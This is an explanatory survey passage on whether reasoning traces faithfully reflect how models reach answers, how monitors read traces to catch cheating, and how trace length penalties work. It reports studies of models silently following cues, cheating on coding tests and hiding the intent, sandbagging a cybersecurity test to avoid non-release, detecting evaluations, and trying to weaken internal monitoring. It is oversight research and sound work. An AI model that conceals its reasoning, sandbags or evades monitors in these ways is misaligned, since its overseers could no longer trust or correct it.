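Many assistants now use software tools to look up a user's emails, notes or browsing history, so a cue can come from a tool as well as from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source matters. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received a cue about the user's political views. The cue either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. The same text was placed in the user's message or returned by a tool call.

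The standard was stricter than in earlier hint tests because the model had to write that it was tailoring its answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also met it less often when they had to infer the preference.

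The share of answers in which the model follows the preference without recording its decision is $F(1-D)$, where $F$ is the share of all answers that follow the preference and $D$ is the share of those in which the model records its decision. For example, if $F$ is 50% and $D$ is 60%, the model follows the preference without recording its decision in 20% of all answers. The share of such answers was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool cues than for user cues.

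Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and answers took the preferred one only 43–58% of the time. A model that ignored a tool's result could still choose the preferred side, and it would have no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but a model's position can also vary from run to run.

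They also told the models to state how each source had shaped the answer. The gap between how often the models silently followed tool cues and how often they silently followed user cues narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently followed user cues more often, which is not really an improvement.

The study also tested length more directly than Anthropic's did, by changing the effort setting on the same model. From medium to high effort, gpt-oss-120b's traces became about six times as long, and silent following fell by 5 to 12 points. The model followed the cues about as often at both settings but recorded its decision more often at high effort. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, though its traces grew by half at most. The benefit for gpt-oss is uncertain because longer traces give an automated judge more text in which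 to find a disclosure. But neither model's results suggest that asking a model to reason for longer makes it disclose less.

### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. No readable text can list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace may omit the hint and still describe much of the real reasoning.

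To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question $x$ after trace $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace the model wrote in response to it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the original question without the hint, along with the trace it wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, all three small models tested became more likely to give the hinted answer, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The professor's view might, for instance, lead a model to write a paragraph about the strengths of option C, which then makes it more likely to choose C.

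This is good evidence that such traces aren't just added after the model has made its decision. But a person reading the paragraph about option C still wouldn't learn that the professor had influenced the answer, and hint tests measure that omission.

Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and counted a success if at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, a small Gemma model succeeded nearly 90% of the time on professor hints, although extra samples hardly helped the small models on two other kinds of hint. A model that mentions a hint in only 5% of its traces would score $1 - 0.95^{16} = 56\%$ on this measure, but someone checking a real decision usually has only one trace. Also, only 36% of the mentions the automated judge reported were real.

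A model can also mention a cue that it didn't use. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore warns against treating more acknowledgement as more faithfulness. Its experiments adjusted models' internal activity to make them acknowledge cues, and tracked how often the models used cues without acknowledging them. On MMLU, the rate of unacknowledged use fell from 0.31 to 0.05, but the effect was much smaller on GPQA and another test.

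### Does the answer depend on the text?

Researchers can also alter a trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a chat model of 175 billion parameters, which typically wrote about four sentences before answering. They cut the text off after each sentence, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The two scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, so zero means that the text made no difference:

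| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, text cut | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Challenge, harder school science | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

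The model depended most on its written reasoning on tasks where it did worst without that reasoning. In one algebra problem, it had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and picked a wrong option. On easy science questions, it nearly always gave the same answer however they changed the reasoning. The LogiQA result shows that the model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it, since reasoning added only one point of accuracy there.

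Rewording the traces left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. Replacing the text with dots didn't help. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On a separate set of addition problems, models relied on their text less as they got larger and more as the problems got harder.

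### Steps with little or no effect

Current traces are far longer than four sentences, and some parts may matter while others don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them and measuring how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. A step's score is the average size of the two movements:

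$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big).$$

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The step scores the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative, because they look like reasoning but hardly affect the answer.

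On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

A low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored the step, since the same result may appear elsewhere in the trace. The model may also be right to disregard an altered line, such as one with a 4 where its working should have a 1. The clearest evidence that models ignore steps comes from traces in which the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on the altered earlier steps. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed the check, moving it towards the pattern they had found in high-scoring steps. At best, this corrected about 51% of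 those answers, so the models could often have used the check but didn't.

A few steps seem to have most of the effect on the answer. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek scored above 0.3. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, looked for influential sentences by resampling, which means restarting a model many times from chosen points in its trace and comparing the answers it reaches.

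### Answers settled before the text shows it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning Theater* that resampling can take too much compute for long traces from very large models, so they trained probes instead. These are small networks that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. A second language model read only the text up to that point and judged whether it contained a final answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model finds one in the text, the model being tested is writing as though the answer were still open.

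They measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the reader rose over the course of the trace. A score near zero means that the two improved together:

| Model | MMLU, easier | GPQA-Diamond, harder |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On one MMLU question, on the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first favoured the answer that fits an older version of the language. At step 38, the model identified the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

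A probe can predict an answer that the model might still change, so the probe's confidence alone doesn't prove that the answer is settled. But forcing the models to answer early produced similar results, with scores of 0.505 and 0.010 for DeepSeek-R1. Answers also tended to become predictable earlier in larger DeepSeek models, as Lanham and colleagues' results on model size suggest.

Changes of mind in the text were more common when the model was unsure. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. Boppana and colleagues' conclusion that such remarks are genuine when they appear is too strong, because even in the most confident traces, one step in 50 expressed a doubt or discovery when no matching change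 was visible in the probe's prediction.

### Can irrelevant text help a model?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University goes further and argues that people should not regard traces as reasoning at all. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) bases this argument partly on maze experiments, which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues describe in detail in *Beyond Semantics* (2025).

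They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line a model wrote. For some models, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log of a different maze. These are the shares of new mazes that the models solved:

| Type of maze, in training and test | No traces | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
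|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| With loops | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The irrelevant traces worked at least as well as the correct ones. Even the models trained on correct traces often produced an invalid trace and then a right answer. In a version of the experiment that varied difficulty, 93% of the right answers to the easiest mazes had a fully valid trace, compared with 52% for the hardest mazes. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on the mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

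Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of training traces matters more than their meaning. Accuracy fell when they mixed a small share of irrelevant traces into the training data, but recovered as that share approached 100%. The small transformers that solved 3SUM with rows of dots had also learned to use text with no relevant content.

The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without describing how the model found them, so an "aha" in a trace is not proof of an insight. It is weaker evidence that the meaning of the text makes no difference to ordinary reasoning models. The maze models learned from text that the researchers had deliberately made irrelevant, and one illegal move could invalidate a log of thousands of tokens. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave largely consistent results, but it was also trained on irrelevant traces. Without such training,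 content does seem to matter, as Wang and Reid's comparison of filler with real explanation showed. Lanham and colleagues' model also followed the mistakes they had inserted into its working.

### When the task needs the text

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). On an easy task, a trace can be a rationalisation of an answer the model could have given at once, but on a hard one it can be a necessary part of the computation. The important question is therefore whether the model needs the text to do the task. Gema and colleagues explain the argument that a long enough chain of dependent steps, as in repeated squaring, has to go through the trace.

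This explains why cutting the text changed many algebra answers but few easy science answers, and why DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal activity on GPQA but not on MMLU. Kambhampati's view doesn't predict that pattern, though it does explain right answers that follow invalid traces. The two views are compatible if a model needs to write something to solve a problem but doesn't need to write a method that a reader would consider valid.

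A model can follow a hint that the answer is C without any calculation, however hard the question is, so Anthropic's finding that disclosure fell on harder questions need not contradict the necessity argument. Anthropic acknowledged that its tasks weren't difficult enough to require a trace. Emmons and colleagues used more complex hints. If the hint were a puzzle whose solution named the right option, and solving it took dozens of calculations, each depending on the last, a model would probably have to write some of them down. A reader would then notice working that had nothing to do with the question.

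A task that forced earlier models to write out their reasoning may no longer do so as models improve. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can solve problems in a single step that earlier models could solve only with a reasoning trace.

Even when a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, only the influences that take a lot of computation have to appear in it. For example, a model choosing between suppliers might need 3,000 tokens to work out the costs, while an unstated preference for one supplier determines which delivery estimate it uses. Every line of the calculation could be necessary and correct, and the reasoning would still omit the preference that decided the answer.

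## Is long reasoning easier or harder to monitor?

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the evidence it sees. The monitor is usually another language model, which may read the reasoning trace, the model's actions (its tool calls and final answer) or everything. An overseer rarely needs to know every influence on a model's answer. To stop a coding agent from cheating, for example, the overseer only needs to know that the agent is about to cheat.

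For a given model, longer reasoning traces are generally easier to monitor than shorter ones. But GPT-6 Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor and is much better at controlling what it writes in them. Other recent models show some of the same changes.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for reading traces. It is a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and several other organisations. A model that reasons in human language may write down an intention to misbehave, and a monitor can look for it. The paper accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as with every other known form of oversight, and recommends reading traces alongside existing safety methods. It also describes this opportunity for monitoring as fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

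### Three kinds of test and one score

To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the model really did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, uses three kinds of test that make this possible.

An intervention test works like a hint test, but it uses many runs with and without a change to the request. The monitor has to find signs that the change influenced the model. In one test, the researchers told the model that it would not be released if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One resulting trace contains the line "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

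A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of those methods, and the monitor looks for evidence of it. In an outcome-property test, the result is enough to show what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

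None of these tests requires the trace to be faithful. A trace can leave out most of how the model wrote its code and still reveal that it planned to trick the code's tests. The score also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that if a model wrote an accurate account in French, a monitor that didn't understand French could learn nothing from it.

They score each combination of model and monitor with

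$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs, or runs with whatever property the monitor is looking for, that the monitor catches. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating runs and clears 95% of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores zero. The intervention tests use an adapted version of the formula.

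Guan and colleagues chose this score because more common ones depend on how often a model misbehaves. F1, for example, combines the share of cheating runs a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor is right about 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones. Its F1 is 0.99 if half of all runs involve cheating, but 0.66 if only one in 100 does, because half of its alarms are then false. A model that cheated less would therefore look harder to monitor. The g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, which makes it suitable for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a person would have to check.

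In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can measure their own models the same way.

### More text, more evidence

When Guan and colleagues ran models at different effort settings, monitorability tended to rise with trace length. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the actions, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. Monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor had only actions or short traces. OpenAI reports that it was also very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that the model is trying to please the user.

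Changing the effort setting gives better evidence than comparing long and short traces a model writes at one setting. The result also agrees with the earlier experiment in which gpt-oss-120b more often recorded its decision to follow a user's preference at high effort. However, the true positive rate depends only on runs where the model cheated, and a model may cheat on different tasks when it reasons for longer. If those tasks require more planning, the cheating could be easier to spot for that reason.

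Even padding can help a monitor. A remark such as "this is arguably cheating" may not affect the code the model writes next, but it shows the monitor what the code is for.

OpenAI found that, at a similar level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. It trained a series of models that differed about a hundredfold in the computing power used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning and ran each at a range of effort settings.

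Suppose a large model solves 70% of a set of tasks using 1,000 reasoning tokens on each, and a smaller one solves 68% using 6,000. A developer that chose the smaller model would lose two percentage points of accuracy and pay for more computation, but its monitor would have six times as much reasoning to read. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax. Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. OpenAI's comparison also ignored waiting time, which could matter more to customers than a small loss of accuracy.

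A developer can also get more text to monitor by questioning the model after it has finished. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", leaving the original trace in view, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the model wrote in response. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had originally used little effort, and repeated questions improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, apparently because the models revealed less in their replies than in their reasoning about what to say. These results are preliminary, but the method is attractive because a developer can save it for suspicious cases.

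### Can a monitor lose its way in a long trace?

A person reading 50 pages may miss an important sentence. If monitors had the same problem, a long trace could hide misbehaviour just by being long. The upward trend in Guan and colleagues' results suggests that, at the lengths they tested, the additional evidence usually outweighs any such effect. Monitors could still fail in particular cases, since an average can rise while some long traces become harder to follow.

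OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, mentions two such failures in a test of whether an agent gets the user's consent before it acts. OpenAI says long traces from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol confused the monitor about whether approval came before the code ran, and about which clicks counted as the action needing approval. Two cases are very little evidence, and OpenAI lists them under a monitor that was supposed to see only the model's actions, so it is unclear how the traces could have confused it.

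False alarms may be the bigger problem with long traces. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's honest traces sometimes mentioned temporary hacks that the model later removed, or timing tricks, and these looked suspicious to the monitor. A longer trace has more room for passages like that. If a monitor misreads one innocent passage in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about 1% of traces with 10 passages and nearly 10% of those with 100.

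Stronger monitors can make better use of a long trace. When OpenAI let monitors reason for longer about o4-mini's behaviour, their results improved faster if they could see the model's trace than if they saw only its actions. A cleaner test of whether length itself affects monitoring would add irrelevant reasoning to traces that reveal misbehaviour and measure how many the monitor then missed. Comparing effort settings can't isolate length, because a model at high effort writes different reasoning as well as more of it.

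### Can models control what they write?

All of this assumes that a model doesn't shape its trace for the monitor. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning trace contains or looks like. High controllability is a bad sign for oversight because a model that can change its trace on request might also be able to change it to mislead a monitor.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results. It introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing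 to comply, but still did not comply afterwards.

Longer reasoning made control harder. This may be partly because a model following an instruction about the whole trace can slip in any sentence, so longer traces have more chances for a mistake. If a model follows the instruction in 99% of sentences, and slips are independent, it will complete a 10-sentence trace without a mistake 90% of the time, a 100-sentence trace 37% of the time and a 500-sentence trace less than 1% of the time. One slip may be enough for oversight if it occurs in the sentence that mentions the cheating.

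Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. The controllability score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, fell more than tenfold while it trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but that nobody understood why it was so low or knew whether it would stay low.

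### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

That soon changed. OpenAI found that in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Since these traces are similar in length, Astra's tendency to produce shorter ones can't explain the difference. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

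Two of OpenAI's examples illustrate this control. In one, Astra had to solve a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters throughout its trace. It did so, and the trace looked odd but was readable. In the other, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then gave the right answer.

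The second trace is useless to a monitor, but the question only required the model to remember a name. If it had required a long calculation, Astra would probably have had to write down some of the working. Following an instruction about capital letters is also much less worrying than leaving out a subject, so a score of 60.9% doesn't mean Astra can hide its reasoning 60.9% of the time.

Astra's traces also tell a monitor less when nobody has asked it to change them. In tests where OpenAI gave the model no incentive to evade the monitor, these were the results compared with GPT-5.6 Sol:

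| What the monitor saw | GPT-6 Astra's monitorability |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the first gap comes from the length of the traces. At medium effort, Astra's traces are much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. Using fewer tokens makes Astra cheaper to run, but it also leaves less evidence to monitor. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

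On two others it didn't: one tested whether a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's answers to health questions, and the other checked for destructive actions. The patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that appeared unrelated. Hint tests are designed to detect this kind of concealment, and a longer trace didn't remove it in these tests.

The wording of Astra's traces also affects how easy they are to monitor. On impossible coding tasks, they often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's traces more plainly described getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate disguise, and attributes most of the gap on short traces from that test to the monitor's threshold for flagging a trace as suspicious. But a monitor trained or prompted to look for open admissions will do worse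 as models become more euphemistic.

The better result for actions is partly real. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes other gains to quirks of the tests or to misbehaviour that was easier to spot. Actions also can't replace traces entirely. A monitor can tell from the command alone that a model is deleting a database, but if a model does badly at safety research, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose.

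### Models that know someone is reading

In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra shortened its reasoning traces disproportionately when told that a monitor reads them. Users and models can also learn how the monitoring works from public documents. If models tend to write shorter traces when they expect to be monitored, developers who run tests without mentioning the monitor will overestimate how much reasoning is available to it in real use.

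Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技's article on AISI's December findings. In AISI's tests, Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test. If a model nearly always suspects a test, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

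Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at its highest. Longer reasoning may make Astra suspect a test more often, or it may only give the model more room to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway. It is hard to tell which, because the measure counts only what the model writes, and a model that inferred it was being tested but wrote nothing would score zero.

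AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly instructed to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty once a trace ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI's report gives no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use.

When researchers told recent models to evade oversight, the models got past some monitors more often than earlier models had, but monitors that could see everything the model wrote and did caught far more. Outside such tests, OpenAI's agents have sometimes tried to weaken the company's monitoring of its internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that they had successfully manipulated it.

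### No sign of encoded reasoning

The most serious possibility is encoded reasoning, in which a model hides the reasoning it relies on within ordinary-looking text. For example, a model might appear to discuss a recipe while its choice of words encoded the steps of an attack plan. Long traces would then be no safer than short ones, and could be worse, because they would give the model more space for hidden reasoning.

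OpenAI found no sign that Astra can do this. If a task required written reasoning, the model seemed unable to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter statement released the same day, concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The tests had a good chance of detecting encoded reasoning, though failing to find it doesn't prove that a model can't do it. The researchers knew what Astra was supposed to be working on, and a model that could encode its reasoning should have completed hard tasks without obvious signs of them in its reasoning text. Guan and colleagues similarly argue that if strange words and grammar in a trace hide information the monitor needs, the monitor's score should fall, whether or not anyone can explain them.

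That limit will change as models get better at solving tasks without writing out their reasoning, so the next model may not show its reasoning on a task where current models reliably do.

### Punishing the thought instead of the act

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model during training whenever a monitor spotted a plan to cheat. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read its reasoning traces. GPT-4o caught far more cheating by reading the traces than by looking at the model's actions alone.

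They then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. With too much, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention. A model can avoid a penalty on bad thoughts equally well by dropping the plan or by leaving it out of the trace.

Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the trace, even if the model behaves somewhat worse without it. They called this loss a monitorability tax, some months before Guan and colleagues used the term for smaller models that reason longer. Guan and colleagues later rewarded models for changing their traces, and their tests detected the resulting drop in monitorability.

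OpenAI has disclosed that it applied such pressure by accident when it graded traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of traces for Astra, so something else would have to explain that model's much better control.

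### Why is monitoring getting harder?

OpenAI's first clues were that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and that it rose along with the model's ability to work without a written trace. OpenAI was also quite confident that architectural changes had not caused the increase. It left open whether architecture had contributed to unwritten reasoning, the focus of most of the public argument about recurrent depth.

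OpenAI's November 2026 study, which Pachocki co-authored, looked at these two abilities separately. Besides linking unwritten reasoning to architecture and to better text prediction, it found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability. It measured prediction by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens that actually come next, then

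$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. Lower perplexity probably helps a model reason without writing because ordinary text often skips steps. If a textbook leaves out the working before "and therefore x =", a model has to work out the result within its layers to predict it.

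The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's earlier results, but differences between the studies may explain this. In December 2025, two of the company's large training runs showed no meaningful loss of monitorability, but that study measured what a monitor could detect, not how well the model controlled its trace. The March 2026 results showed control over the trace collapsing in OLMo, a small model, during training that covered only mathematics. A model trained on a wider range of tasks may get more practice at following detailed instructions, which could carry over to its trace. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that much larger training runs might behave differently.

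The November study acknowledges that measuring these two abilities is an imperfect substitute for measuring monitorability. Unwritten reasoning shows how much a model could leave out of its trace, and controllability shows how far it could change the trace on request, but neither shows how often it would do these things when it misbehaves. Even so, the study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

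Some critics outside OpenAI think the company's own evidence should worry it more. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that every improvement in perplexity tends to increase what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their models. The correlation seems strong, but it doesn't show that better prediction is the cause, because other things also change between generations of models, including their size and number of layers. The cause may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to build the next model, since these things usually change together.

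Before Astra was released, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued in *Red Alert* (2026) that a technique showing less of the model's reasoning was a step in the wrong direction. He wrote that better monitoring might have prevented an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face. Later evidence supports his concern about monitoring more than his focus on one technique, because OpenAI's results suggest that ordinary improvements in pretraining, which every leading developer is pursuing, also contribute to the problem.

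In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI says it will accept only a limited further loss of monitoring unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, on training models to confess, and on ways to reverse the increase in control. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that researchers elsewhere have had some success with training that restores monitorability.

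*astra is hard to monitor* doubts that any of this will be ready in time. It says OpenAI has no promising backup plan, and expects that within a year, reading traces will very probably no longer serve the purpose the company now relies on it for. AISI is more measured and still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

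## Can reasoning be shortened without losing accuracy or oversight?

Developers can shorten reasoning traces by penalising length during training, teaching a model to keep to a token budget, stopping traces early, or skipping reasoning on requests that don't need it. Each method can save many tokens with little loss of average accuracy, though the loss can be larger on hard problems. Shortening a trace may also remove text that a monitor needs.

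### Penalising length

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and every 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.15. On a hard problem, a correct solution of 8,000 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong guess of 200 tokens scores −0.03, so the model would learn to guess.

Applying the penalty only to correct answers fixes this. Luc Feron and a co-author used such a reward in *side effects of length penalty in rl*:

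$$R = c\,\big(1 - \alpha\, S(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{L - \mu}{s}.$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the response's length, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same question. $S$ is a curve that rises from 0 for very short responses to 1 for very long ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer always earns at least 0.6:

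| Response | Every token penalised | Only correct answers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess, 200 tokens | −0.03 | 0 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | −0.20 | 0.71 |

The corrected penalty has the most effect on questions the model usually gets right. On these questions, a long correct response scores below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. When nearly every response to a question is wrong, a correct one scores well above average regardless of length.

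Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, penalise only the text after the first right answer. If a correct trace of 1,000 tokens first states the answer at token 400, it loses 0.6 points. If the model makes a mistake, catches it and reaches the right answer at the very end, it loses nothing. Before this training, they fine-tuned their models on the shortest correct response out of eight. These are averages over seven tests of mathematics, science, coding, common sense and reading long documents:

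| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7,619 | 5,884 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,298 | 6,344 | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7,294 | 4,280 | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6,272 | 5,133 | 50.3% | 50.4% |

Qwen3-8B used 36% fewer tokens on MATH-500, about 25% fewer on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, and only 11% fewer on a coding test. A good penalty should produce roughly this pattern, since harder problems have less unnecessary reasoning to cut. The model doesn't seem to have avoided the penalty by stating its answer later, though it could have in principle. On AIME, the trained model did better than the original model did when the original's traces were cut at the first right answer, so training had also shortened the work before the answer.

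Some penalised models even do better than unpenalised ones, as the best version of Qwen3-4B did on AIME in Nohara and colleagues' experiments. But training on one kind of problem can encourage shortcuts on another. Feron and a co-author trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at a time instead of checking each word. It went back to checking each word when they asked it to work step by step. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME had held up, so a developer that tested only mathematics would have missed the problem.

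### Training a model to meet a budget

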